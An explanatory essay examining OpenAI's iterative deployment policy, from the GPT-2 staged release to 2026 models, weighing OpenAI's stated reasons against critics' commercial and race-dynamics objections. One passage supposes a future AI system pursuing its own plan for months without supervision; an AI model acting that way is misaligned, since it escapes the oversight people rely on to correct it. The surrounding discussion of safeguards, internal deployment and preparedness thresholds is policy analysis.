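# OpenAI's iterative deployment and whether it would continue without competitors

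## What iterative deployment is and where it came from

Iterative deployment is OpenAI's name for its policy of releasing successively more capable AI systems to the public and using what it learns from each to prepare the next. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory and now sells access to its models to consumers, businesses and programmers. The company presents the policy as a safety measure that gives people and institutions time to adjust and exposes problems while they are still small. Critics say that a company with models to sell would release them anyway. Some observers also suspect that competition between developers determines the release dates. If either is right, it is unclear how much of the policy would remain without competitors.

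OpenAI (2024) gives the company's most compact definition of iterative deployment in a comment to the NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy. It defines the phrase as gradually giving people more capable AI, for their own benefit, and helping society get used to it. The definition doesn't specify what counts as gradual, and OpenAI has described this differently from year to year.

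### Three things the phrase can cover

The phrase sometimes refers to small steps in capability from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) says the company wants to deploy each more powerful system in turn because it considers a gradual transition to AGI (artificial general intelligence, which the document describes as AI generally smarter than humans) better than a sudden one. On this reading, the public should never meet a system much stronger than the last. This reasoning assumes that AI capability grows in steps small enough for lessons from one system to apply to the next. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) openly adopts that assumption and describes the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems, but it concedes that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

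Widening access gradually is separate from improving models gradually, since a company can release even a much more capable model to a few users first. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), OpenAI promises to release models to "a steadily broadening group of people". It had held GPT-4 back for more than six months after training it, and in April 2023 it was offering the model to paying ChatGPT subscribers and hoped to give others access. According to *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the earlier models GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT also began as private trials, and OpenAI dropped its waiting list once it felt better able to detect misuse.

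A developer can control who uses a model through staged release or gated access. Staged release means releasing one system in steps, by model size or by group of users, over weeks or months. Gated access means letting only vetted organisations or people use a model. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranges the options on a scale from fully closed to fully open, with staged release near the closed end, and treats gating as a further choice that a developer can combine with several of the others. Both methods depend on the developer keeping control of the model's weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that anyone with enough computing power can copy and run. Solaiman cites as a warning the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose weights leaked 12 days after its makers first let people use it on a hosted service.

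Gating can be a brief stage before general release. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company opened its new flagship model to a small group of trusted partners first in June 2026, at the US government's request, and planned to make it generally available within weeks. OpenAI used the preview partly to test whether its safeguards, the measures that limit harmful use or behaviour of a model, stopped misuse and whether they hindered legitimate security work. Sol's safeguards included training the model to refuse certain requests, classifiers (programs that screen the output as the model produces it) and monitoring of accounts.

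The phrase can also mean public release, as opposed to internal deployment. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model for real work, including AI research, whether or not outsiders can use it. A developer could build ten models, each slightly better than the last, use all ten internally and release only the tenth. The public would then see all the improvement at once.

Outsiders would have trouble noticing this. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes how developers configure internal systems differently from the ones they sell, give them more privileged access and use them for higher-stakes tasks, while most legal obligations begin only at external release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that economic and strategic incentives may quickly increase the number of systems that never leave the company.

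A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the term by capability, with no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it. A model that was at the frontier when it was released therefore falls behind when a stronger one appears, even if only the developer's staff can use the stronger model.

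### From the Charter to ChatGPT

OpenAI did not start out with this policy. Its 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles, contains no commitment to release systems in steps. OpenAI was then publishing most of its research, but it wrote in the Charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future, while sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. In the same year, OpenAI deleted a line from its mission statement about wanting to share its plans and capabilities openly, as the programmer Simon Willison found by comparing successive versions.

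OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence over how AGI affected society. It also feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

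The first real test of the expectation about openness came within a year. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model had 1.5 billion parameters (or weights) and was trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. It could write coherent paragraphs, at least on familiar subjects and after a few tries. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and fake or abusive posts. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and released a much smaller version. OpenAI quoted its Charter as having anticipated such a moment, but called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right.

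The decision divided researchers. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), an essay from the teaching group fast.ai, set out a case for releasing the model, a position its author thought had received little careful attention. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that media had never been so easy to fake and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

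In February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It announced its plan for a staged release in a May update. In total, it released four sizes of the model over nine months.

| 2019 | Largest version open to everyone | What else OpenAI shared |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes; the two larger models, with selected partners only |
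| August | 774 million | A model legal agreement for sharing models between organisations |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI paused between releases so that people could assess each version, discuss what it meant and look at the effects of its release before the next one came out. From the beginning, it also considered what other developers could do. In February the company acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce its results, and hoped that holding back the model would limit how many did so at first. In May it justified releasing the 355-million-parameter version partly by its belief that many others could already train something similar. By August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters.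 OpenAI had no product to sell at this point, so the only pressure came from replication.

Research by OpenAI's partners in the meantime raised some concerns. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain found that 72% of one group of readers judged hand-picked GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. In the post releasing the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI said that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models. A later Cornell survey gave the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. OpenAI counted the full model's small gain over the 774-million version in favour of releasing it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies.

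OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the post that accompanied the full model in November, reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The company had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no instances of anyone doing it. This finding is limited because the public had only the smaller versions until November, so nobody could have observed how people would use the full one. Misuse would also have been hard to detect, because OpenAI's detector identified about 95% of the full model's text, and the company had estimated in August that a usable detector would need at least 99.9% accuracy. It admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. Others had released larger language models by then, so the final stage can have offered little protection. OpenAI said it was finishing the sequence to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

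In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the worry about GPT-2 was misplaced but led the company to discover iterative deployment. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, has disputed the company's later account of the episode and argues that the gradual release of GPT-2 already reflected iterative deployment.

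In June 2020 OpenAI offered its next system, GPT-3, through a programming interface, or API, which let approved customers use the model on OpenAI's own servers (OpenAI, 2020). It gave three reasons for not releasing the weights, listing revenue first and the ability to respond to misuse third. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT, free of charge, as the latest step in its iterative deployment (OpenAI, 2022). The chatbot then drew money and political attention to the whole field.

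Each GPT-2 release was irreversible, because OpenAI could not recall weights that others had downloaded. With the API and ChatGPT, it could watch how people used a model, cut off those who abused it and charge the rest, so it learned from users and sold to them through the same service. This makes it harder to tell why OpenAI releases its models, since its safety reasons and its commercial reasons support much the same behaviour. The releases have continued. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company calls its frontier model for complex work, on 17 November 2026.

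### What it would mean for the policy to survive

One way to separate the two kinds of reason is to imagine that the competitors are gone. A company without rivals would still have customers, computers to pay for, and investors to satisfy, so it would almost certainly keep selling something. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a deployment decision as covering how and under what conditions a system becomes available, as well as whether it does. A developer without rivals might sell last year's model and keep the best one for its own research, or it might release its best model every few years, in one large step. In both cases it would keep releasing new products, but it would no longer be practicing iterative deployment.

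A release decision depends on whether the developer thinks it has time to wait, so the question doesn't require a complete absence of rivals. A secure lead is enough, meaning a capability advantage that the developer expects no rival to close before its next few release decisions. OpenAI had a lead with GPT-2, but by its own account it has never had a secure one.

The question is whether a developer with a secure lead would keep releasing its most capable models to the public in small steps and using what it learned from each to prepare the next. For the answer to be yes, the developer's best models have to reach people outside the company reasonably soon after its own staff start relying on them. There is no exact cutoff in months, but a gap that keeps growing would be the warning sign. The public also has to encounter the intermediate levels of capability, since under Altman's version of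 the policy, society contends with "each successive level". And experience with one release has to affect the next, whether by changing the model, its safeguards or the decision to release it at all.

A developer with a lead could release models less often and still follow the policy if it also slowed development, because each release would still be a small step. If it slowed only its releases, the gap between what it had built and what the public knew about would grow.

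Gated access is harder to classify. Limiting a model to trusted partners for a few weeks, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, fits the policy well enough. Limiting it to trusted users permanently would preserve some of the learning but remove most of the public's chance to adapt, so it would continue the policy only partially at best. OpenAI's 2025 statement also mentions possibly releasing technologies that an AI has developed instead of the AI itself. That would fall outside the policy even if the technologies were useful, because patients who take a drug designed by a model don't learn anything about living with the model.

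The reason for a change in policy also matters. OpenAI said in 2023 that it would significantly alter its plans for continuous deployment if the harms of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits. A leading developer that stopped releasing models because its newest one was too dangerous might well have stopped even with rivals close behind. Only a change that the lead made possible or attractive would show that competition had been sustaining the policy.

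## OpenAI's case for releasing AI gradually

OpenAI has explained iterative deployment in several short public documents, mainly *Planning for AGI and beyond* in 2023, *How we think about safety and alignment* in 2025 and *Our principles* in April 2026. They cover much else besides, and the reasons for the policy lie scattered through them. Put in order, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People will go on developing more capable AI, because stopping for good is neither possible nor desirable.
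2. Theory and laboratory tests cannot show a developer everything a system will do, or everything people will do with it.
3. Ordinary use of a system reveals some of what the tests missed.
4. AI capability grows in steps small enough for lessons from one system to apply to the next.
5. People and institutions need time and first-hand experience to adjust, and their mistakes cost less while AI is still fairly weak.
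6. Wide access spreads the benefits of AI and stops a few organisations from holding all the power over it.
7. For now, these gains outweigh the harm that released systems do.

OpenAI concludes that it should release increasingly capable systems and learn from each one, as long as the gains outweigh the harm.

### The three benefits

OpenAI argues that releasing AI gradually teaches developers things they could not have predicted. In 2023 the company wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which made it very hard to plan "in a vacuum". Users try things that testers never think of, and the developer sees what goes wrong and can then change the model or its safeguards before the next system arrives.

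In its 2024 comment to the NTIA, OpenAI described working with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 in their operations. It could do this only because the models ran on servers that OpenAI controlled. The example is a good argument for releasing a model through an API instead of publishing its weights, but a weaker one for releasing the model at all, since the hackers could not have abused a system that nobody outside the company could use. To justify releasing the model at all, OpenAI would need to show that what it learned from the hackers made a later and more dangerous model safer, and it didn't show this.

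ChatGPT's launch is better evidence that internal testing has limits. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026), Brockman, who also co-founded the company, recalled that about 200 people tested the chatbot before launch and that OpenAI had to pay them to use it. GPT-4 had already finished training, so staff saw mostly flaws in the older GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. They planned a quiet launch to practise running the servers before GPT-4 came out. Demand then broke every system they had, including the login page. The people who knew the technology best had failed to predict its popularity, which is different from failing to predict a danger.

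OpenAI tests for the worst dangers itself rather than relying on release to reveal them. For example, it tested whether GPT-4 could help someone create a biological threat, and concluded that the model added no significant risk. Nobody would want to discover such a danger from users, so the argument for learning from release is strongest for common, recoverable harms, such as scams, and weakens as the possible damage grows.

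The second benefit is that gradual release gives society time to adjust. OpenAI argued in 2023 that a gradual transition lets people and governments see what is happening, adapt the economy, pass regulation, and work out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". A regulator that has already written rules for a weak system has staff and working definitions when a stronger one arrives. But society can only use this time if people notice what the released systems can do, and they may not. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) remarked on how little daily life had changed after computers learned to converse, and called the gap between what AI can do and how most people use it "immense".

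Brockman gave another reason in April 2023, when Chris Anderson, the head of TED, asked him why there wasn't a huge risk of something terrible emerging. Brockman replied that the way AI becomes integrated with the world is itself "incredibly emergent", meaning that it produces effects nobody designed, and he offered this as one reason to deploy incrementally (excerpted in the blog The Hammock Papers, 2025). If he is right, studying a model in isolation would not be enough, because some of the effects researchers need to study don't exist until people start using it.

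The third benefit is wider access to AI. In 2023 OpenAI expected this to produce more and better research, decentralise power and bring in ideas from more people. In 2026 Altman contrasted a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with one in which many people share power. A weakness in this argument is that access to a model doesn't give users control over it. People who use ChatGPT gain an ability, but OpenAI still sets the terms and can withdraw the service. Altman partly concedes this when he adds that democratic processes, and not only AI laboratories, should settle the key decisions about AI.

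OpenAI's leaders also defend the policy by describing the alternative. In the same TED conversation, Brockman described it as building a very powerful system in secret, working out its safety afterwards and hoping to have got it right at launch. Altman described a similar alternative at Stanford University, after an interviewer asked him about OpenAI's finances. In the recording, STVP's *Is Developing AI Worth the Money* (2024), he calls ChatGPT "mildly embarrassing at best", says it is important to "ship early and often", and imagines OpenAI building AGI "in a basement" while the world walks along blindfolded.

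The comparison favors iterative deployment because total secrecy until launch is about the worst alternative. A developer could also let outside researchers test a model it never sells, or publish a description of what the model can do without releasing it. To show that public release is the best policy, OpenAI would have to compare it with these options too.

### Why the argument needs continuity

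The benefits of learning and of time both depend on the continuity assumption, the fourth premise above, which OpenAI explained in 2025. If progress is continuous, each AI system resembles the next, so deploying one helps developers prepare for the next and improves safety. OpenAI says it once expected a discontinuous jump, in which AI systems would go from solving toy problems to being able to change the world. A developer who expects such a jump can only practice for it, by treating today's systems with far more caution than their abilities seem to call for. OpenAI says it withheld GPT-2 for this reason. OpenAI also noticed that whether people saw the launch of ChatGPT as a setback for safety or a chance to learn depended on which view of progress they held.

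Critics of the assumption fear that the next system could do something quite new, such as pursuing its own plan for months without supervision. If it could, records of how people had misused chatbots would be little help in predicting how it might fail, laws written for chatbots might not fit it, and people would have spent years preparing for the wrong thing. Wide access would still spread the benefits of AI, but a company could spread them just as widely by giving everyone its strongest model at once, so this is not a reason to release AI gradually.

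AI progress reaches the public in small steps only if it is smooth and the company doesn't skip releases, and OpenAI has itself given reasons to doubt that progress will stay smooth. In 2023 it expected the transition to AGI to end quickly even if it began slowly, because an AGI might be able to speed up its own development. In November 2025 OpenAI described two schools of thought. According to one, AI is a normal technology that will leave people time to adapt, as the printing press did. According to the other, superintelligence will develop and spread faster than any technology before it. OpenAI wrote that if society couldn't adapt to this in the "normal way", typical regulation probably wouldn't achieve much, and developers would have to work closely with the governments of several countries.

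The company has since become more definite about what would cause such an acceleration. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicted that within a few years AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress. They expected that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research alongside its staff.

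Faster progress would create a problem that OpenAI did not address in its 2023 version of the argument. To keep each step small, OpenAI would have to release models more often, which would give people less time to get used to each one. If it kept the same interval between releases, the steps would grow. Gradual release is meant to provide both small steps and enough time to adjust, but if progress is fast enough, a developer can provide only one of them unless it also slows its research.

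### From learning to resilience

In 2025 OpenAI gave much the same reasons for iterative deployment as it had in 2023: to understand safety and misuse better, give society time to adapt and put the benefits of AI into people's hands. The main addition since then is resilience, which Altman and Pachocki define as the organisations, systems and people that help society anticipate AI-driven disruptions, withstand them and recover quickly. They compare AI to the car, which became broadly beneficial only after societies added seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests. Earlier, in November 2025, OpenAI had compared resilience to cybersecurity, a field of software, standards and emergency teams that reduced the internet's risks to a level people could live with.

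In April 2026 Altman presented resilience as "an expansion of our long-held strategy of iterative deployment". OpenAI learns from deployment by watching how people use a model, then repairs the model or its safeguards. Resilience adds defences that other people build outside the model. Altman's examples are countermeasures that would work against any pathogen, in case a model makes new pathogens easier to create, and the rapid use of AI to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure as models become better at hacking. He writes that no laboratory can ensure a good future alone. He adds that resilience is not OpenAI's only safety strategy and that the company still has to make the systems themselves safe.

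OpenAI had outlined this idea two years earlier in its comment to the NTIA, where it suggested giving operators of critical infrastructure early access to powerful models so that they could improve their defences. It compared this to responsible disclosure, in which security researchers keep a newly found flaw quiet until the people responsible have had time to fix it. Resilience can therefore justify withholding a model from the public for a while, whereas OpenAI's original argument was mainly for giving the public access.

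Distributing power has also become a more prominent part of OpenAI's case. In 2023 decentralised power was listed as one of several benefits of wide access. In 2026 "democratization" came first among Altman's five principles, and in June he and Pachocki wrote that a future with broadly distributed power is safer. This gives OpenAI a reason to release models even when it expects to learn little from doing so.

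### When OpenAI says it would hold back

Each of the three main documents allows OpenAI to depart from gradual release. In 2023, OpenAI named three kinds of harm that might one day lead it to change its plans for continuous deployment: helping malicious actors, disrupting society and the economy, and accelerating an unsafe race.

In 2025 OpenAI gave more detail about what it might do if a model's risks became unacceptable even relative to its benefits. It would probably test the model in secure, controlled settings while it looked for ways to reduce the risks. It might also run the model in a restricted environment, limit it to trusted users, or release only technologies the model had developed.

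The 2026 wording is broader. Altman could imagine periods when OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", which would mean letting users do less so that society could cope better. He promised to be open about when, how and why the company's principles change. He also expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work".

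That last possibility goes beyond release decisions, because pausing development would also keep the public from falling further behind OpenAI's private models. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki supported an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown in frontier development when safety and resilience needed to catch up. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported.

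These clauses have no thresholds. OpenAI had a more exact rule in its Preparedness Framework, the procedure it uses to rate how dangerous its models are. In 2024, the company said it rated each model from low to critical in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. It would not deploy a model rated high or critical unless safeguards brought the risk down to medium, and it would not train a critical one without such safeguards. Outsiders can compare a decision with a rule like that, but not with a promise to change course when the balance shifts, because OpenAI decides when that has happened. Under the 2025 wording, a developer could restrict its best model to trusted users and cite safety even if its real aim was to keep the model for itself.

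### Sutskever's change of view

Some support for gradual release comes from Ilya Sutskever, who set up a company to avoid it. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until he left in 2024. In June of that year, he started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In its founding statement, SSI called itself the first "straight-shot" laboratory, with a safe superintelligence as its only goal and product. It said product cycles would not distract its researchers and its business model would insulate them from short-term commercial pressure. Hetzner (2024) noted in *Fortune* that the founders had not made clear how they would cover the company's costs in the meantime.

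By November 2025 Sutskever was less sure. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, he answered "maybe". He still saw merit in staying out of the market, where companies join a "rat race" and face difficult trade-offs. But he said he now placed more importance on "AI being deployed incrementally and in advance", and that this might affect SSI's plans.

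His reason was that people, including most who work in the field, have trouble imagining AI systems that don't exist yet. He argued that reading an essay about powerful AI is merely interesting, while watching an AI do something is a different experience. He predicted that as AI became visibly more powerful, fierce competitors would begin to cooperate on safety, governments and the public would want to act, and AI companies would become much more paranoid. His argument adds a step that OpenAI mostly takes for granted, which is that institutions need to believe there is something to prepare for, as well as have time to prepare. A working system may persuade them when a forecast would not.

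Patel himself made the argument about learning, saying that aircraft and Linux became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. Sutskever replied that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, and that the only question was what to release first. That choice matters a great deal, because if the first product is already superintelligent, the public will have missed every earlier level of capability, however slowly the company widens access. Sutskever softened his position by comparing the system he had in mind to a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and learns each job after starting it. At least some of that system's growth would happen in public view.

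Sutskever is not a neutral outsider, since he spent years at OpenAI. But he was speaking against the straight-shot plan on which he had founded his own company, which makes his change of view more credible than another endorsement from Altman would be. However, the first reason he gave for perhaps abandoning that plan was the practical one that superintelligence might take a long time to build. A company with nothing to sell may want to release something for reasons unrelated to safety.

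SSI was slow to act on the new view. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported that by late July 2026 SSI had raised more than $7 billion without releasing a notable model or research paper. Announcing their partnership that month, NVIDIA (2026) and SSI said that new hardware would expand SSI's computing power by an order of magnitude. Sutskever said the aim was to scale up research. At the end of August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that one investor, Gavin Baker, expected a first language model within days, while Sutskever stayed silent. It also reported that some investors were thought to be pressing him for progress towards a product. If that pressure led to a first release, the release would be weak evidence that he had acted on his argument about showing people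 the technology.

### Where rivals enter the argument

None of the three benefits in OpenAI's argument depends on competition. If one developer were far ahead, its users would still find failures that its testers had missed, institutions would still need time to adapt, and wide access would still spread power. Wide access would arguably matter more in that case. When several companies are at the frontier and one holds back, the public can still use the others' models, and the company can learn from their release. If the only company at the frontier held back, nobody outside it would gain experience with the newest capabilities, and it would have the concentrated power that Altman warns against.

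The 2023 exit clause treats rivals as a reason for caution, since releasing a model might accelerate an unsafe race. As stated, then, the original argument for continuing applies as much to a developer with a secure lead as to one with close competitors. It concerns what such a developer ought to do, and most of the benefits it lists would go to other people.

The newer argument from resilience depends more on competition. Brockman described to Stratechery what OpenAI calls the Defender's Window, the period in which defenders can use a model's hacking abilities before attackers get similar ones. He criticised the instinct to restrict such models tightly, because the field keeps moving and defenders lose time. This is a reason to release quickly only if somebody else is catching up. A developer that expected no rival to build a comparable model for years could keep its model from attackers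 by not releasing it, and defenders would have much less to fear in the meantime.

Even if one developer had a secure lead, defences would still be needed, since OpenAI expects frontier capabilities to spread widely eventually. But there would be more time to build them, and the developer could use that time to give hospitals, software maintainers and power companies gated access to the model. It would then need one of the older reasons to justify releasing the model to everyone. Brockman gave one in the same answer, when he said it was very important that such capabilities not stay locked up forever in a small number of laboratories.

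## The view that iterative deployment is a commercial rationale

Few of OpenAI's critics deny that a developer learns something by releasing a model. They object that the policy requires little sacrifice from OpenAI now and postpones the precautions that would require more. The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, imagined ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists ask as soon as climate change becomes a real threat, and pumping oil as usual until then. The promise might be sincere and well drafted, but it would not change how the company behaves now, and ExxonMobil would decide for itself when the threat had become real.

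### Small steps at full speed

Alexander's main argument starts from OpenAI's premise that society needs time to adjust. He wrote that a developer that meant this would release one system, then hold back the next until society had fully adapted and alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, had learned everything they could from the first. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023 and was planning to announce GPT-4 within a few months. Alexander thought nobody could believe that society had even partly adapted to any of these. As he saw it, OpenAI was gradual only in the sense that it didn't do all its research in secret and release the results at once.

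People are still adapting to smartphones, so a developer that waited for full adaptation before each new release would stop after its first. A weaker rule could still work, in which the developer waits until researchers have reported what they learned from the last model, or until regulators have had one chance to respond. OpenAI's main policy documents set no minimum wait of this kind.

Alexander also argued that speed does damage even when the released systems are harmless, because it brings dangerous systems closer. By early 2023, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had recently moved their estimate for the arrival of superintelligence from around 2043 to 2031, which would leave alignment researchers eight years instead of twenty. He suspected the forecasters had overreacted, but held OpenAI partly responsible for the lost time.

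Alexander then guessed at how OpenAI might defend its speed. Suppose a careful developer is two years ahead of careless ones. If it slowed down now, researchers would get two more years to study chatbots that say rude things. They would learn much more from two extra years with the systems that exist just before AI becomes dangerous, so the developer should move at full speed today and slow down then. Alexander also considered that a frightening but limited accident might eventually persuade governments to act. Moving fast now might make that accident happen sooner, leaving five years to respond instead of five months.

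Alexander doubted both defences. DeepMind had once thought it was building a lead, but OpenAI caught up. OpenAI then thought the same, but at least Google, Facebook and Anthropic had models comparable to its GPT models within months. The researchers he spoke to already had as much work as they could handle with existing systems. One told him that the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on. The plan also depends on a company slowing down, after years of hurrying, when its products are worth most.

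The first defence is that moving quickly protects a lead that others threaten. A developer with a secure lead could not use this defence, because it could wait between releases, as Alexander proposed, without losing its position. If it still hurried, it would have to be for some reason other than fear of being overtaken.

### The compute overhang

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI did give one argument for building AGI soon. It wrote that reaching AGI sooner would probably lead to a slower takeoff, meaning slower progress from the first AGI to much more powerful systems, partly because there would be "less of a compute overhang". A compute overhang is existing computing power that AI developers have not yet put to use.

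As a simplified example, suppose that the world's supply of AI chips doubles every year, and that the first AGI needs all the chips that exist today. A developer that builds it now has no spare chips and must wait a year to double its computing power. If everyone stops for five years and someone then builds the same AGI, there will be 32 times as many chips as it needs. The developer could quickly train a far larger version or run 32 copies, and the public would experience five years of growth all at once. Alexander adds that a company that has just spent $100 million on computers needs time to find $1 billion for more, and that other people will notice such a large order.

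In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was in talks with investors, including the United Arab Emirates, to raise up to $7 trillion for making AI chips. In *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) predicted that Altman would not get the money, but noted that even one percent of it would nearly double a year's worldwide spending on chipmaking equipment. Many people working on AI safety believe that a larger supply of chips would bring AGI closer and speed up the takeoff after it. If scarce computing power made early AGI safer, Altman was trying to end that scarcity.

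OpenAI could answer that an overhang consists of idle chips, so a company that uses new chips as they arrive doesn't create one. This is only partly right. The takeoff was supposed to be slow because computing power grows slowly, which would no longer be true if someone built many more chip factories. A company can also move chips from serving customers to training and research at short notice, so a large commercial fleet poses the same risk as a reserve of idle chips.

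The expansion went ahead on a smaller scale than $7 trillion. In October 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimated that OpenAI had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to new computing capacity, against annual revenue of about $13 billion. Altman acknowledged in April 2026 that buying so much computing power on relatively little revenue looked "weird". He defended it as a way to make AI cheap enough for everyone to prosper, and did not mention an overhang.

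Even if the overhang argument is sound, it gives a reason only to build models early, not to release them, since models kept for internal use would put the chips to use just as well.

### Who has to prove what

Miles Brundage's criticism concerns how much evidence should be needed to hold a model back. OpenAI's 2025 statement attributed the caution over GPT-2 to a mistaken belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden jump. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reports that Brundage, who took part in the discussions about that release, replied that none of the caution rested on such a belief. He added that many security experts had thanked OpenAI at the time. He was more worried that the new account was setting up a burden of proof under which concerns count as alarmist and only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger justifies acting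 on them: "otherwise, just keep shipping". OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

Brundage has the stronger case on the history, since the staged release of GPT-2 is hard to distinguish from the policy OpenAI now recommends. His point about the burden of proof is less certain, because OpenAI has also made statements that favour caution. In the 2025 statement he criticised, OpenAI wrote that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. Altman promised in 2026 to err on the side of caution under uncertainty and relax restrictions as evidence comes in. Yet in the same document he called the worry about GPT-2 "obviously" misplaced in retrospect. A precaution can be reasonable even if the danger turns out not to exist, and a company that counts every such case as an error will gradually become less cautious, even if it has promised otherwise.

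Brundage's correction also helps OpenAI in one respect. If the GPT-2 release was already iterative deployment, the policy predates OpenAI's first commercial product, so the company can't have invented it to justify sales. However, Nolan recalls that some critics in 2019 suspected the whole episode was a publicity stunt.

In *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi (2023) would put the whole burden of proof on the companies. He imagined a drug maker announcing that the best way to handle a drug's known safety problems was to sell it gradually. Nobody would accept this, he argued. He wanted AI companies, too, to have to test their products on informed volunteers under controlled conditions before selling them. OpenAI could reply that no controlled trial would reveal how a whole society will use a chatbot. Drug trials are also gradual, as Mizrahi describes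 them, with several phases before approval and further study afterwards. The important difference is that a drug company must convince a regulator before selling to the public, while OpenAI largely judges its own results.

### What OpenAI has said about money

OpenAI has been open about needing revenue. When Microsoft invested in the company in 2019, OpenAI wrote that the most obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". It planned to license some of its technology instead. *Why the nonprofit OpenAI made GPT-3 a commercial product*, a 2020 article on the technology site TechTalks, quoted this passage and concluded that OpenAI was becoming at least partly a product company.

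By then OpenAI had opened its API. When it announced the API in June 2020, it explained why it was releasing a commercial product. The first reason was that such products were one way "to make sure we have enough funding to succeed", and OpenAI expected the income to pay for safety and policy work as well as research. The second was that deploying powerful AI safely would be hard to get right, and working with customers would show what difficulties arise. Critics who see a commercial motive behind the policy are therefore pointing to one that OpenAI stated on the day it began selling access to its models.

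In 2023 OpenAI admitted that the commercial motive could be dangerous. It said it had capped what shareholders could earn partly so that it would have no incentive to chase unlimited profit and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". Its non-profit parent could also overrule commercial interests. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, which by its own 2023 reasoning removed one of the protections against releasing too much. By August 2026 it was preparing for an expected stock market flotation.

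Some readers saw Altman's 2026 principles as a defence of OpenAI's business. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* observed that Altman presents a choice between a few companies and the people, which leaves out a third possibility, a varied market of competing suppliers. Altman's framing lets OpenAI stay at the centre and still call itself a force for decentralisation. Sherwood News suggested the document could also be a defence of advertising in ChatGPT, since OpenAI can only offer good AI free to huge numbers of people if somebody else pays.

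The argument that sales pay for safety depends on the money reaching the people who do safety work. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment research, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He and Ilya Sutskever had run the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling superintelligence. Leike thought that much more of the company's effort should go into preparing for the next generations of models, according to Silicon Republic, and he said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Five people familiar with the team's work supported his account when Fortune (2024) asked them. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but Nolan reports that about half a dozen sources said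 it never kept the promise. OpenAI dissolved the team within days of the two leaders' departure.

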